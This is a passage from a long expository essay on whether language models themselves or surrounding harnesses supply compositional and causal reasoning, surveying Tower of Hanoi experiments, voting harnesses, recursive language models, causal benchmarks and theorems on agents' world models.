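The argument targeted connectionism, the theory that the mind is a network of simple units with weighted connections. Today's language models have the same basic design. A network can learn both thoughts about John and the girl, but somebody could just as well wire it to have only one of them, so the design doesn't explain why people always have both.

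Connectionists can reply that a network can run any program, including one that rearranges symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn agreed, but they held that the network is then only the hardware and the explanation lies in the symbols. *Systematicity redux* presents this as a dilemma in which connectionism either fails to explain systematicity or stops being an alternative to symbols. Researchers proposed several networks as ways out, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether any of them worked.

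A better reply is that symbols don't guarantee systematicity either. Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, recount the philosopher Aizawa's example of a machine that has symbols for John, Mary and loving, but whose program lets it write only "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". If both symbolic systems and neural networks permit such gaps, the argument gives no special reason to think that training can't make a network systematic. Eponon and colleagues conclude instead that both designs are inadequate, and that current AI systems fail because of their architecture.

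The 1988 paper also has an argument about memory, which bears more directly on harnesses. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, can get more tape without changing its program, but a network gets more memory only if somebody adds units, which changes the network. A harness that keeps files for a model works like the extra tape, because it adds memory to the system without changing the weights.

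Early language models seemed to confirm the doubts. In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri and colleagues found that transformers solved multi-step problems largely by matching pieces of computation from their training data, and failed when the pieces were unfamiliar. In *Comprehension Without Competence*, Zhang (2025) saw signs of an architectural limit both in this finding and in models that correctly explained how to compare decimals but then ranked 9.11 above 9.9.

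That picture no longer fits the strongest models. It is hard to see how Claude could have produced a new proof of the Riemann hypothesis by pattern matching, and GPT-6 Astra can solve hard maths problems without writing out any steps. A more useful question in 2026 is how many dependent steps a model can carry out before it makes a mistake.

### Adding disks until the models failed

In the Tower of Hanoi, a stack of disks sits on the left of three pegs, with the largest at the bottom. The player must move the stack to the right peg, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves: 7 for three disks, 1,023 for ten and 1,048,575 for twenty.

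Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested models on this puzzle and three others in *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). The others were Blocks World, Checker Jumping and River Crossing. In Checker Jumping, red and blue checkers in a row have to swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. All four puzzles can be made larger without changing the rules, and a simulator can check every move.

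The main comparison was between models with and without long written reasoning, using Claude 3.7 Sonnet and two DeepSeek models. Each model had 25 attempts at each puzzle size, with up to 64,000 tokens per attempt. The models without long reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles, but reasoning helped on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. On the Tower of Hanoi, the reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Near that point, they also wrote less reasoning than on easier puzzles, although they had plenty of tokens left.

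The models failed at about the same puzzle size even when the prompt gave them the method and they only had to carry it out.

### Two objections and a small error rate

Critics objected that the largest puzzles measured how much a model could write. At an assumed ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 disks about 82,000, which is over the limit. *Comment on The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which Alex Lawsen wrote with Claude Opus, concluded that such tests may fail to distinguish "reasoning from typing". It also urged researchers to check that their puzzles have solutions. Six or more pairs of actors and agents can't cross the river with a boat for three, so no model could have solved those puzzles.

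The revised version of the Apple paper drops Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs, but the main finding still holds. The Tower of Hanoi with eight disks takes only 255 moves, and models typically made their first wrong move at around the 40th. They also failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11 moves.

According to Zhang, the *Comment* also showed that models did better when they wrote a program to solve the puzzle instead of listing the moves. Shojaee and colleagues answer that a student who uses software in a calculus exam hasn't shown that they understand calculus. That seems right if the question is what the model can do alone, but it isn't an objection to a system whose harness runs the program.

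But a small, constant error rate would look much like a collapse, even if a model's reasoning didn't break down at a certain size. DeepSeek-R1 solved the eight-disk puzzle in 18.2% of its attempts. If errors are independent, that corresponds to getting 99.3% of moves right. The same accuracy would give a success rate of 43% with seven disks and 3% with nine. A constant error rate wouldn't explain why the models wrote less reasoning on harder puzzles, so it is probably not the only cause.

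### One move per call

Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, set out to remove the effect of such errors. Their harness, MAKER, calls a model separately for every move. The model receives the previous move, the current position of the disks and this method, which works for any even number of disks:

- If the previous move was not with disk 1, the smallest, move disk 1 one peg clockwise (left to middle, middle to right, right to left).
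- Otherwise, make the only legal move that doesn't involve disk 1.

With two disks, three calls solve the puzzle:

| Call | Previous move | Next move |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | none | Disk 1 from left to middle |
| 2 | disk 1 | Disk 2 from left to right |
| 3 | disk 2 | Disk 1 from middle to right |

The model also writes out the new position, which the harness puts into the next call. No call contains the history of the game, so the input is about as short for the millionth move as for the first.

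The harness discards any answer that has the wrong format or runs past 750 tokens. Meyerson and colleagues first used a program that repaired badly formatted answers, but they found that a formatting error often meant the model's reasoning had gone wrong earlier. Errors were also more common in long answers, with a rate of around 1 in 1,000 for short answers and about 1 in 10 for those over 700 tokens. In one long answer, the model tried to move disk 2 out from under disk 1. It then counted three legal moves where the method should leave only one, and repeated the same reasoning until it ran out of tokens.

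For each move, the harness samples answers from the model until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. Two answers count as the same only if both the move and the new position match exactly.

### Why a few votes are enough

Suppose each vote is right with probability p, and all wrong votes are for the same answer. This is the worst case, because wrong votes split among several answers are less likely to outnumber the votes for the right one.

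Take k = 2. The votes "right, wrong, right, right" put the right answer two ahead, so it wins. Swapping every vote gives "wrong, right, wrong, wrong", and the wrong answer wins. The first sequence has probability p³(1 − p) and the second has probability (1 − p)³p, so the first is (p / (1 − p))² times as likely. Every winning sequence has a mirror image like this. For any k, the winner has exactly k more votes than the loser, so the ratio is always (p / (1 − p))ᵏ. The chance that the right answer wins is therefore

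1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)

A task with s steps succeeds only if the right answer wins every time. If the steps are independent, the chances multiply:

P(success) = (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)⁻ˢ

With 20 disks and an accuracy of 99% per vote, the formula gives these results:

| Lead required (k) | Chance of a wrong move at one step | Chance of getting all 1,048,575 moves right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the first answer counts) | 1 in 100 | practically zero |
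| 2 | 1 in 9,802 | practically zero |
| 3 | 1 in 970,300 | 34% |
| 4 | 1 in 96 million | 99% |

Each extra vote in the required lead makes an error about 99 times less likely, so the lead needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Thirty disks take over a billion moves, and a lead of six votes would still give a 99.9% chance of success.

Voting works much less well when each call covers many moves, because two votes then have to agree on every one of them. By the paper's cost formula, at the same 99% accuracy per move, each move costs 2.7 times as much when a call covers 100 moves as when it covers one, and about 23,000 times as much when it covers 1,000.

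For the full test, Meyerson and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 mini, a cheap OpenAI model without long reasoning. More advanced reasoning models weren't clearly more accurate on single moves and would have cost thousands of dollars more. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, a lead of three gives a 99.9% chance of success. The system made all 1,048,575 moves without a mistake, using a little over three valid answers per move on average.

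### When the votes make the same mistake

The formula assumes that votes on the same move are independent and that every move is equally hard. Suppose instead that the model gets one particular move right only 40% of the time and gives the same wrong answer otherwise. With a required lead of four votes, the right answer wins that vote only 16% of the time, so the chance of finishing the puzzle falls from 99% to 16%. Requiring a larger lead lowers the chance further.

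Meyerson and colleagues tested whether errors recur on the same steps by running GPT-4.1 mini twice on the same 10,000 random steps. No step went wrong in both runs. With so few errors in each run, this result rules out a model that always fails on the same steps, but it doesn't rule out a handful of hard steps among a million.

The full run did contain such steps. If errors were independent, the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves. The number was much higher when the researchers counted long answers and repaired badly formatted ones, and it fell when they discarded both kinds.

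Step 10,241 took 18 rounds of voting. Two of the wrong answers came from reading the same list backwards, which made disk 14 appear to be on top of a peg instead of disk 2. Both answers moved disk 13 onto that peg but gave different resulting positions. The harness therefore counted them as different answers, which split the wrong votes, and the right answer eventually won.

Voting therefore makes success very likely but does not guarantee it. At the refund desk, it could catch an occasional mistake in reading a complaint. It would help little if the threat of a bad review swayed the model every time, because all the votes would be biased in the same direction.

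### Who composed the solution?

The system solved a problem of over a million dependent steps with a model that could not have done so in one go. But five lines of Python produce a solution of the same length, without a model and without errors:

```
def move(n, start, spare, goal):
    if n > 0:
        move(n - 1, start, goal, spare)
        print("disk", n, "from", start, "to", goal)
        move(n - 1, spare, start, goal)
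```

To move 20 disks, this program moves the top 19 out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the 19 back on top. It treats the 19 disks as a smaller puzzle of the same kind, and so on down to one disk. This is a pure form of compositional reasoning, done by whoever wrote the program.

In MAKER, people supplied the method and decided that one move would be one step. They also built a fact about the puzzle into the program that reads the answers, which checks that each disk from 1 to 20 appears exactly once. The model applied a two-line rule to a list of numbers. Meyerson and colleagues distinguish insight, which means finding a plan, from execution, which means carrying it out, and say they tested only execution. They add that the models most often suggest the same method when nobody gives them one.

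The result still counts against the view that composition must be native to the model. The Apple researchers had also given their models a method, but the models failed at around eight disks. The harness let the model carry out a known method reliably by keeping inputs short, recording the position, and taking votes. This requires hardly any knowledge of the puzzle, but dividing the task into steps requires a great deal. The approach works only where somebody can find steps so small that the model's most likely answer is the right one.

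In a smaller experiment, Meyerson and colleagues let the model decide how to split up the problem. GPT-4.1 mini had to multiply two five-digit or two six-digit numbers. In some calls, the model proposed ways to split the problem into two simpler ones and combine the results, and in others it voted on the proposals. The harness repeated this up to a fixed depth. With enough votes, the system solved every five-digit problem and 95% of the six-digit ones. People had still designed the cycle of splitting, solving and combining, but they hadn't told the model how to split a multiplication.

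### Models that divide the task themselves

In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) let the model do more of the work of dividing the task. Their harness stores the user's input as a variable in a Python session and gives the model little more than the input's length. The model writes code to look at parts of the input, cut it up and call a model on the pieces. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes the basic idea as opening a separate context for a subproblem and returning only the answer.

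Suppose the refund desk has 1,000 complaints and wants every pair that describes the same fault. A model in this harness might write:

```
faults = [ask_model("Name the fault in a word or two: " + c)
          for c in complaints]
pairs  = [(i, j) for i in range(1000) for j in range(i + 1, 1000)
          if faults[i] == faults[j]]
```

The first statement calls the model 1,000 times, once per complaint. The second compares all 499,500 pairs without calling the model again. Python combines the results, but a model wrote the instructions for doing so.

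One of the tests, OOLONG-Pairs, requires this kind of comparison. In another, OOLONG, the model must label nearly every entry in a long text and add up the results. The table gives scores out of 100 for GPT-5, with the smaller GPT-5 mini answering the calls on the pieces.

| | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 alone | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Can write code, but not call a model on the pieces | 36.0 | 43.9 |
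| Can also call a model on the pieces | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| The pieces can be divided again, up to three levels deep | 58.0 | 76.0 |

The texts in OOLONG-Pairs fit easily into GPT-5's context window, so lack of space doesn't explain its score of almost zero. The test has only 20 questions, so the smaller differences are uncertain, but the gain from almost zero to 58 is not in doubt.

The harness depends heavily on the model's ability to write code. Qwen3-Coder, an open-weight model, scored 48.0 on OOLONG with one level of calls and 32.0 with three. It often made syntax errors, and more levels gave it more chances to make them.

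### A better plan, written overnight

LongCoT is a benchmark of problems made up of linked subproblems, which models can often solve separately but not together. Zhang and Khattab, in *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, tried the recursive harness on an easier set of about 500 of them. They used GPT-5.2, the best model in the original benchmark paper, though OpenAI has since released much stronger ones. These are the percentages solved:

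| | All | Maths | Chemistry | Computer science | Logic | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 alone | 38.7 | 26.0 | 37.0 | 40.4 | 53.6 | 36.6 |
| With the recursive harness | 50.6 | 5.6 | 50.0 | 11.0 | 86.7 | 93.0 |
| With the harness and hints | 65.6 | 32.0 | 52.0 | 46.0 | 99.0 | 99.0 |

The harness helped most in logic and chess, where the model could write a program to solve the problem. In maths and computer science it made the results much worse. The model often tried to solve a subproblem by brute force, and the run crashed or timed out. Sometimes it divided the problem sensibly, but then it rarely checked the answers that came back.

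Zhang then had Claude Code read the failed runs and write advice for the next attempt. The advice described how the subproblems depended on each other, included an invented worked example and warned against brute force. It raised the score in every subject. But Claude Code had read runs on the same problems used to score the second attempt, so the improvement may not carry over fully to new problems.

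Similar advice generally made GPT-5.2 worse when it worked without the harness. Zhang and Khattab think the model could recognise the right division but had trouble keeping track of it in written reasoning. This resembles the Apple result, in which including a correct method in the prompt didn't help either. Knowing how to divide a task and carrying out the division seem to be separate abilities, and a program can supply the second more easily.

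In *The "Mismanaged Geniuses" Hypothesis*, Zhang, Li and Khattab (2026) argue from work of this kind that current models are already good enough for the next big advance, and that poor use of individual calls is holding them back. Most harnesses divide the task in a way that people designed, which works for a narrow set of problems and soon goes out of date. They would rather give the model a flexible way to divide tasks and train it to do so well. Each call would then receive only the kind of problem it handles well, even if the whole task was unlike anything in training.

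The hypothesis holds only if models divide tasks well or can easily learn to. The LongCoT results partly support this. GPT-5.2 did not find good ways to divide maths problems without help, but another AI system provided the help at a person's request.

The evidence from training is more encouraging. Zhang, Li and Khattab report that Qwen3-4B, a small model in the recursive harness, at first solved almost none of the problems in a test with million-token texts. After training only on much simpler problems with 32,000-token texts, it solved all of them. In the experiments by Gai, Block and Risteski, small students failed to reproduce a search without the harness. Qwen3-4B kept the harness and learned to direct it, which seems much easier.

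A model that chooses how to divide a task also determines how much the task costs. If the refund desk's model had written code that made a separate call for every pair of complaints, it would have made 499,500 calls instead of 1,000. At a tenth of a cent per call, the bill would have been about $500 instead of $1. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the cost of such calls can grow rapidly and leave the problem to future work. A spending cap in the harness would stop the loop, but it would not give the model the cheaper way to compare the complaints.

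## Causal reasoning: what a causal calculator can take over

The division view assigns both combining and causal reasoning to the model. In the Tower of Hanoi and the route search, programs did much of the combining. The computer scientist Judea Pearl and others have turned a large part of causal reasoning into rules of calculation that a program can also apply.

### Three levels of question

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels:

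- **Association** is about what tends to go together. Do treated patients recover more often than untreated ones?
- **Intervention** is about what an action would change. Would more patients recover if the hospital treated everyone? Pearl writes do(treatment) when somebody sets the treatment, as opposed to merely observing who received it.
- **Counterfactuals** are about what would have happened otherwise. Would this patient, who had the treatment and recovered, have recovered without it?

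Data at one level do not in general settle questions at the next. Suppose a hospital assigns a treatment by coin toss, and 70% of treated patients recover against 60% of the others. This answers the question about intervention, because treating everyone would add 10 percentage points. But it fits two very different groups of 100 patients:

| | Recover either way | Recover only if treated | Recover only if untreated | Never recover |
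|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless treatment | 60 | 10 | 0 | 30 |
| Risky treatment | 30 | 40 | 30 | 0 |

In both groups, 70 patients recover with the treatment and 60 without it. For a treated patient who recovered, the chance that they needed the treatment to recover is 10 in 70 in the first group and 40 in 70 in the second. A larger trial would only estimate the same two recovery rates more precisely. To tell the groups apart, you need an assumption from outside the trial, such as that the treatment never prevents a recovery.

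Inferring the effects of interventions from associations is just as uncertain. Elias Bareinboim and colleagues proved in 2022 that even complete knowledge of the associations between variables almost always leaves some questions about interventions unanswered.

### One table, two answers

Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients who were not part of a trial. Each record has a yes-or-no entry, Z, which is 1 for half of the patients.

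| | Treated patients who recovered | Untreated patients who recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Z = 1 | 200 of 400 (50%) | 40 of 100 (40%) |
| Z = 0 | 90 of 100 (90%) | 320 of 400 (80%) |
| All | 290 of 500 (58%) | 360 of 500 (72%) |

Treated patients did better in each group but worse overall, a pattern called Simpson's paradox. It arises because patients with Z = 1 tended to recover poorly, and 80% of the treated patients had Z = 1, compared with only 20% of the untreated. Whether the treatment helps depends on what Z is.

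Suppose Z means that the patient was severely ill on arrival, and that doctors gave the treatment mostly to such patients. The causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its direct effects, then has arrows from Z to treatment, from Z to recovery, and from treatment to recovery. The raw comparison is unfair because the treated patients were sicker to begin with. The remedy is to weight each group by its share of all patients:

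P(recovery | do(treatment = x)) = Σ_z P(recovery | x, z) · P(z)

With treatment this gives 0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 90% = 70%, and without it 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 80% = 60%. The treatment helps by 10 percentage points.

Now suppose Z is a complication that the treatment can cause, so the arrow now points from treatment to Z, and suppose nothing that affects recovery influenced who received the treatment. The raw comparison is then correct, and the treatment lowers the chance of recovery by 14 points. It raises the share of patients with the complication from 20% to 80%, and the complication lowers the chance of recovery by 40 points, which reduces overall recovery by 0.6 × 40 = 24 points. The treatment's direct benefit of 10 points brings the net loss to 14.

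A short program can compute either answer, and a general version exists. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) describes the theory behind it. For any causal graph of this kind, Pearl's rules and an algorithm he published with Ilya Shpitser determine whether the available data can settle the effect of an action. If the data can, the algorithm supplies the formula. If doctors had also responded to patients' general frailty, which affects recovery but which nobody recorded, the program would report that no formula exists. Given the graph, a harness can therefore guarantee a correct calculation, or a refusal to answer if the data are insufficient.

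But the table can't show which graph is right, because both fit its numbers exactly, and data on more patients wouldn't change that. Choosing between them takes information from outside the table. A program can check the dates in the records, and if staff entered Z before the treatment began, Z can't be a complication of it. A program can also analyse a new trial with random assignment, in which Z would be about equally common in both groups if it were severity on arrival, but not if it were a complication. Dates don't rule out an unrecorded cause such as frailty, though, so somebody who knows how hospitals work still has to judge what is missing from the graph.

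Language models have a lot of this kind of knowledge. *Exploring Causal and Compositional Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Gjerde, Cheung and Lagnado, 2025) tested everyday causal knowledge by asking for substitutes for common tools. For carrying water without a glass, for example, the choices included a plate, a fork and a swimming cap. The plate and the fork are closely associated with a glass, but only the cap will hold water. When prompted to assess each object in turn, OpenAI's GPT-4o (2024) chose correctly 85.0% of the time, compared with 85.8% for people. Having this everyday knowledge is different from calculating with a causal graph, and tests that mix the two are hard to interpret.

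### High scores without the graph

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, was designed to test causal calculation. A program generates a small causal graph with probabilities, describes it in words, and writes a yes-or-no question at one of Pearl's three levels. The program also computes the correct answer, so it can produce unlimited new questions. Early models scored slightly above chance, and current reasoning models regularly exceed 90%.

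Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) make a strong case in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs* that these scores do not show causal reasoning. A model can answer many CLadder questions about an average effect by comparing the first two probabilities in the text and checking whether the question asks about an increase or a decrease. This rule is almost always right on such questions. But a model that applied it to the hospital's overall recovery rates would wrongly conclude that a helpful treatment is harmful.

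Clarke and colleagues showed how easily a model can learn such patterns. They trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier that does no causal reasoning, on surface features of the questions, and it scored 87%. Four open-weight language models that had probably not been trained on CLadder scored between 52% and 64%. All four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 examples and above 94% after 16,000, although the largest had about ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

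Deleting the causal graph and the background description from the questions lowered the accuracy of five leading models by only 0.6 to 4.2 points, even though no valid calculation is possible without them. Models with high CLadder scores did no better than chance on CounterBench, which has similar questions.

Clarke and colleagues think the models learned the patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data. That is likely but hard to confirm, because most companies don't publish that data. The patterns are in the numbers and the phrasing, so they would also explain why the scores hardly changed when Jin's team replaced the nouns with nonsense words. That result once looked like evidence of real reasoning. The deletions show that a model can score highly without using the graph, but it may still be able to use one.

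### Adding up effects along a path

The complication example required adding a loss of 24 points through the complication to a direct gain of 10, for a total loss of 14. Maasch, Hüyük and colleagues (2025), in *Compositional Causal Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, call this ability compositional causal reasoning. It covers working out a total effect from its parts, or a missing part from the total and the other parts.

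They have a model work out the same quantity in two ways, once as a whole and once from its parts, then compare both answers with the truth and with each other. If the true total is −14, a model that gives −10 both ways is consistent but wrong. A model that gives −14 for the whole and −20 for the sum of the parts is right about the whole but inconsistent.

In a test of seven models from the Llama, Phi and GPT families on a maths word problem, errors increased with the complexity of the causal path for every model except OpenAI's o1. Its long written reasoning may explain the exception, as it did on other multi-step tasks, but one model is weak evidence.

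Maasch and colleagues also describe an indirect way to obtain a causal estimate, in which the model answers only simpler questions and a program performs the causal inference on its answers. This removes errors in combining the effects, however long the path, and leaves only errors in the simpler answers.

### Inferring the rules from experiments

CLadder's questions come with a graph. In *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026), models have to infer it from the results of experiments.

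A simple example shows why experiments help. Suppose two switches, A and B, are always both on or both off. Perhaps B copies A, or A copies B. To find out, you can force A on while both are off. If B comes on too, then B copies A, and if B stays off, it doesn't copy A.

The benchmark's puzzles have more variables, each either 0 or 1, and the rules combine them with "and", "or", "not" and two similar operations. The model sees tables of results from experiments in which certain variables were forced to certain values. It has to write a rule for every variable that depends on others. A program then runs the rules on the experiments the model saw and on new ones. The model gets credit for rules that give the correct results, even if they are written differently from the originals.

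The table shows the percentage of puzzles for which a system's rules reproduced every result, old and new. Puzzles in the first column include an order in which every cause comes before its effects. Those in the second omit this order, and those in the third also omit which variables have no causes among the others. The first two columns cover 250 puzzles each and the third covers 100.

| | Order given | Order hidden | Starting variables hidden too |
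|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 34.4 | 29.2 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 29.2 | 16.4 | 0.0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 26.0 | 12.0 | 3.0 |
| Program that first proposes a graph | 59.6 | 62.0 | 53.0 |
| Program that searches for rules directly | 59.6 | 53.6 | 56.0 |

The two conventional programs did much better than the language models, and hiding information hardly affected their results. The program that starts by proposing a graph found rules that fit all the visible experiments in 99.6% of the puzzles in the first two columns. It still failed about two fifths of the time on new experiments, because several sets of rules fit the same evidence. Even experimental data may not determine the causal model if there are too few experiments.

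For 100 of the puzzles, Batzoglou added experiments until no known rival set of rules still fit. Whenever a language model then found rules that fit the visible experiments, those rules also fit all the new ones. The remaining difficulty was searching for rules that fit the visible experiments.

Models did far better when they received a working set of rules and had to write a different set that also fit the visible experiments, then name an experiment that would tell the two apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 95% of these tasks, but solved only 11% of the matching puzzles with the order hidden when it had to find the rules itself. Successful answers mostly made small changes to the supplied rules, so this task was easier in several ways. Still, the models could propose an experiment that separates two explanations, which is a useful causal skill.

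The comparison is a little unfair to the models, which could not use tools. An agent with a programming environment could have written a search program itself. The programs also had three things that hospitals rarely have: a complete list of the variables, a complete list of the operations a rule may use, and exact data.

### Agents with data and code

CausalDS, the benchmark by Leban and colleagues, tests agents that can run code. Each agent receives a written story, a table of data and a sandbox without internet access. A program generates the data from a hidden causal model, so it can score the answers exactly.

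In one story, farmers receive a subsidy to irrigate their fields. Their decision also depends on how easily water passes through the soil below, which nobody has measured and which directly affects erosion. Comparing erosion on irrigated and dry fields therefore mixes the effect of irrigation with that of the soil, and no adjustment for the recorded variables can separate the two. If the causal graph does not determine a task's answer, an agent passes only if it declines to give one.

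The results are averaged over three runs of a 100-task exam. About 34 tasks had answers that were either right or wrong, including the decision to decline. The last column gives the typical error of the numerical answers, scaled so that tasks can be compared.

| Model | Right-or-wrong tasks passed | Median error of numerical answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 0.084 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 81.4% | 0.186 |
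| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 0.223 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 78.7% | 0.140 |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 0.080 |
| Kimi K3 | 66.7% | 0.099 |

GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, two open-weight models, produced numbers about as accurate as Astra's but passed far fewer of the other tasks. With code available, good numerical estimates no longer require the best model. The models still differ in how well they recognise from a story what the data can and can't settle, though with so few tasks the smaller gaps mean little.

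The scoring program handled that recognition easily, using two software libraries that apply the known algorithms to the true graph. The agents could have run the same algorithms, but they had only the story, so they first had to turn it into a graph. Astra now does this very well, at least on short synthetic stories. It used about 5,100 tokens per task, compared with 236,000 for GLM 5.3.

Writing the graph down seems to help weaker models. In *Externalized CPDAG Summaries Improve LLM Causal Deduction* (2026), a model records a summary of the graph in a fixed format before it answers. It draws a link as an arrow only if the link has the same direction in every graph that fits the data, and as a plain line otherwise. On 1,162 questions, 180 of which had the answer yes, the summary reduced the number of yes answers Qwen3.5-27B missed from 61 to 28, and its wrong yes answers from 27 to 20. For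 the hospital's table, a correct summary would have three plain lines and no arrows.

For many counterfactual questions, nobody has a causal graph to give the calculator. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests models on open-ended questions that require tracing the long-term consequences of a changed premise through several interacting causes. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models, with 64.62, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 with 59.11. Those models predate Astra, and scores for free-form answers are less certain than a calculated result. A causal calculator would add little on such questions until somebody had decided which causes to include.

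### Reading a causal model off an agent's decisions

*Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that, under certain conditions, a capable agent needs a causal model of its own, even if a program can calculate effects and search for rules.

The theorem concerns an agent that makes a decision in an environment whose variables influence one another. Someone may intervene in that environment, for instance by giving every patient on a ward a new drug. The agent finds out what has changed and has to decide well without further training. According to the theorem, if the agent can do this for a very large set of changes, anyone who knows its goal and all its decisions can reconstruct the causal graph and the probabilities of everything that affects its success.

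The proof relies on these assumptions:

- The decision does not influence the variables on which success depends. Predicting whether a patient will recover fits this condition, but treating the patient does not.
- No single decision is best in every situation.
- The agent copes with every change that resets variables without regard to the others, and with every random mixture of such changes.
- The environment is not one of a few finely balanced exceptions, in which some cause never makes a difference to the best decision.

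The proof works by finding the point at which the agent changes its prediction. Suppose an agent at the hospital earns a point for correctly predicting whether the next patient will recover. An experimenter announces that the patient will receive the treatment, but that with probability 1 − q something else will make recovery impossible. If r is the chance of recovery after treatment alone, the overall chance is q × r. The best prediction is recovery when q × r is above one half, so the agent switches at q = 1/(2r). An experimenter who sees it switch at 71% can work out that r is 70%. The same procedure works for patients who don't receive the treatment.

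| | Chance of recovery if Z is severity | Agent switches at | Chance of recovery if Z is a complication | Agent switches at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient treated | 70% | q = 71% | 58% | q = 86% |
| Patient untreated | 60% | q = 83% | 72% | q = 69% |

The agent only predicts recovery or no recovery, but the experimenter can tell which account of Z is true from the points at which the agent switches between the two predictions. By repeating the procedure for each variable while holding the others fixed, the experimenter can recover the whole graph. This is the true graph, not just the agent's beliefs about it, because the theorem assumes that the agent decides optimally in the real environment.

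Richens and Everitt extend the result to agents whose decisions fall slightly short of the best. The reconstruction then has errors that grow in proportion to the shortfall, and it may miss weak causal links. They also prove the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after any such change.

The third assumption is very demanding, and existing agents seem far from meeting it. In *CausalGame* (2026), which tests agents in games, Claude Opus 4.7 averaged 68.6 over 14 scenarios but scored 32.0 in the one with a shifted environment. An agent that can handle only some changes needs to have only part of the causal model. Richens and Everitt expected that the first assumption could be dropped, and *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) cites a later paper that, judging by its title, drops it.

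### Goals with many steps

The second theorem, from *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025), concerns agents that act on their surroundings over many steps. It assumes an environment with fixed rules and a finite number of states, all visible to the agent, which can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, or a choice between such sequences, and its depth is the number of subgoals. The theorem also assumes that for every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance.

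From such an agent's choices, one can calculate the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. These probabilities together make up a world model, which is enough to simulate the environment. The error in each is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The proof again uses a switch in the agent's choice. Suppose a robot presses a door button that works 70% of the time, and the agent has to choose between having the door open at most r times in ten presses and having it open more than r times. When r is 6, "more than 6" is the better choice, with a 65% chance of success. When r is 7, "at most 7" is better, with a 62% chance. This switch shows that the button works about seven times in ten, and more presses would give a finer estimate.

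Long goals matter more than a high success rate. For P = 0.7, an agent that does half as well as possible on goals of depth 100 reveals P to within about 9 percentage points. An agent that does only a tenth as well as possible on goals of depth 10,001 reveals it to within about 2.

Richens and colleagues also tested a version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Each agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not apply, but the procedure still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. They suggest that people could extract world models from capable agents this way, which might supply the models that the verifiers in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* need. However, a 20-state environment is far simpler than a hospital, and the theorem doesn't cover environments that the agent can only partly observe.

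This world model contains less causal knowledge than the one in the earlier theorem. It predicts what follows from the agent's own actions, but it doesn't show which of two variables that change together causes the other. An agent could therefore reach every goal in a fixed environment without knowing whether Z causes the treatment or the treatment causes Z, which it would need to know only if somebody intervened.

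Richens and colleagues prove that nothing can be recovered from agents that optimize only for the next step. Such an agent may choose the best action without storing how likely each outcome is.

### Where the causal model is

The theorems support the view that general intelligence requires causal knowledge. They are not enough to support the division view, which also places that knowledge in the trained network.

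Both theorems are about a policy, the rule that determines what an agent does in each situation. Richens and Everitt explicitly leave open how the agent arrives at it, so a harness could do some of the reasoning. Suppose a hospital's system consists of a language model, a causal calculator and a file containing the correct causal graph with its probabilities. The language model turns each announcement, such as "every patient now receives the drug", into a command for the calculator, which works out the best prediction. This system decides correctly after every change, so an experimenter could reconstruct the graph from its decisions, as the theorem requires. But the graph is in the file, so deleting the file would remove the ability without changing any of the network's weights.

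Richens and colleagues write in their conclusion that a capable agent's activations must encode a world model, since its policy is a function of them. This is true if the agent is only a network. In the hospital's system, the policy also depends on the file and the calculator's code, so it doesn't follow that the network contains the graph. Bakshi's rule that notes stored outside the network don't count would exclude this system, but the theorems don't justify that rule.

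Their result about short-sighted agents suggests how far this can go. In the Tower of Hanoi harness, the model chose one move per call. If a system of that kind could reach any goal in its environment, the theorem would apply to the system as a whole but not to the model, because the model only had to find the next move.

The file covers only one hospital, but a general agent would also have to handle places for which nobody has prepared a graph. If a system can run experiments on a known list of variables, a search program can produce such a file, as in ReplaySCM. Otherwise, a person or a language model currently has to read that Z stands for "severity on arrival", recognise that illness comes before treatment, and think of unrecorded factors such as frailty.

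## How much a harness adds: studies on weak and strong models

Researchers can measure how much outside parts, such as the hospital's causal graph, help a model by giving it the same tasks with and without a harness. Repeating the comparison with stronger models also tests the prediction that models will learn in training to do what the harness does.

### Rules written by a stronger model

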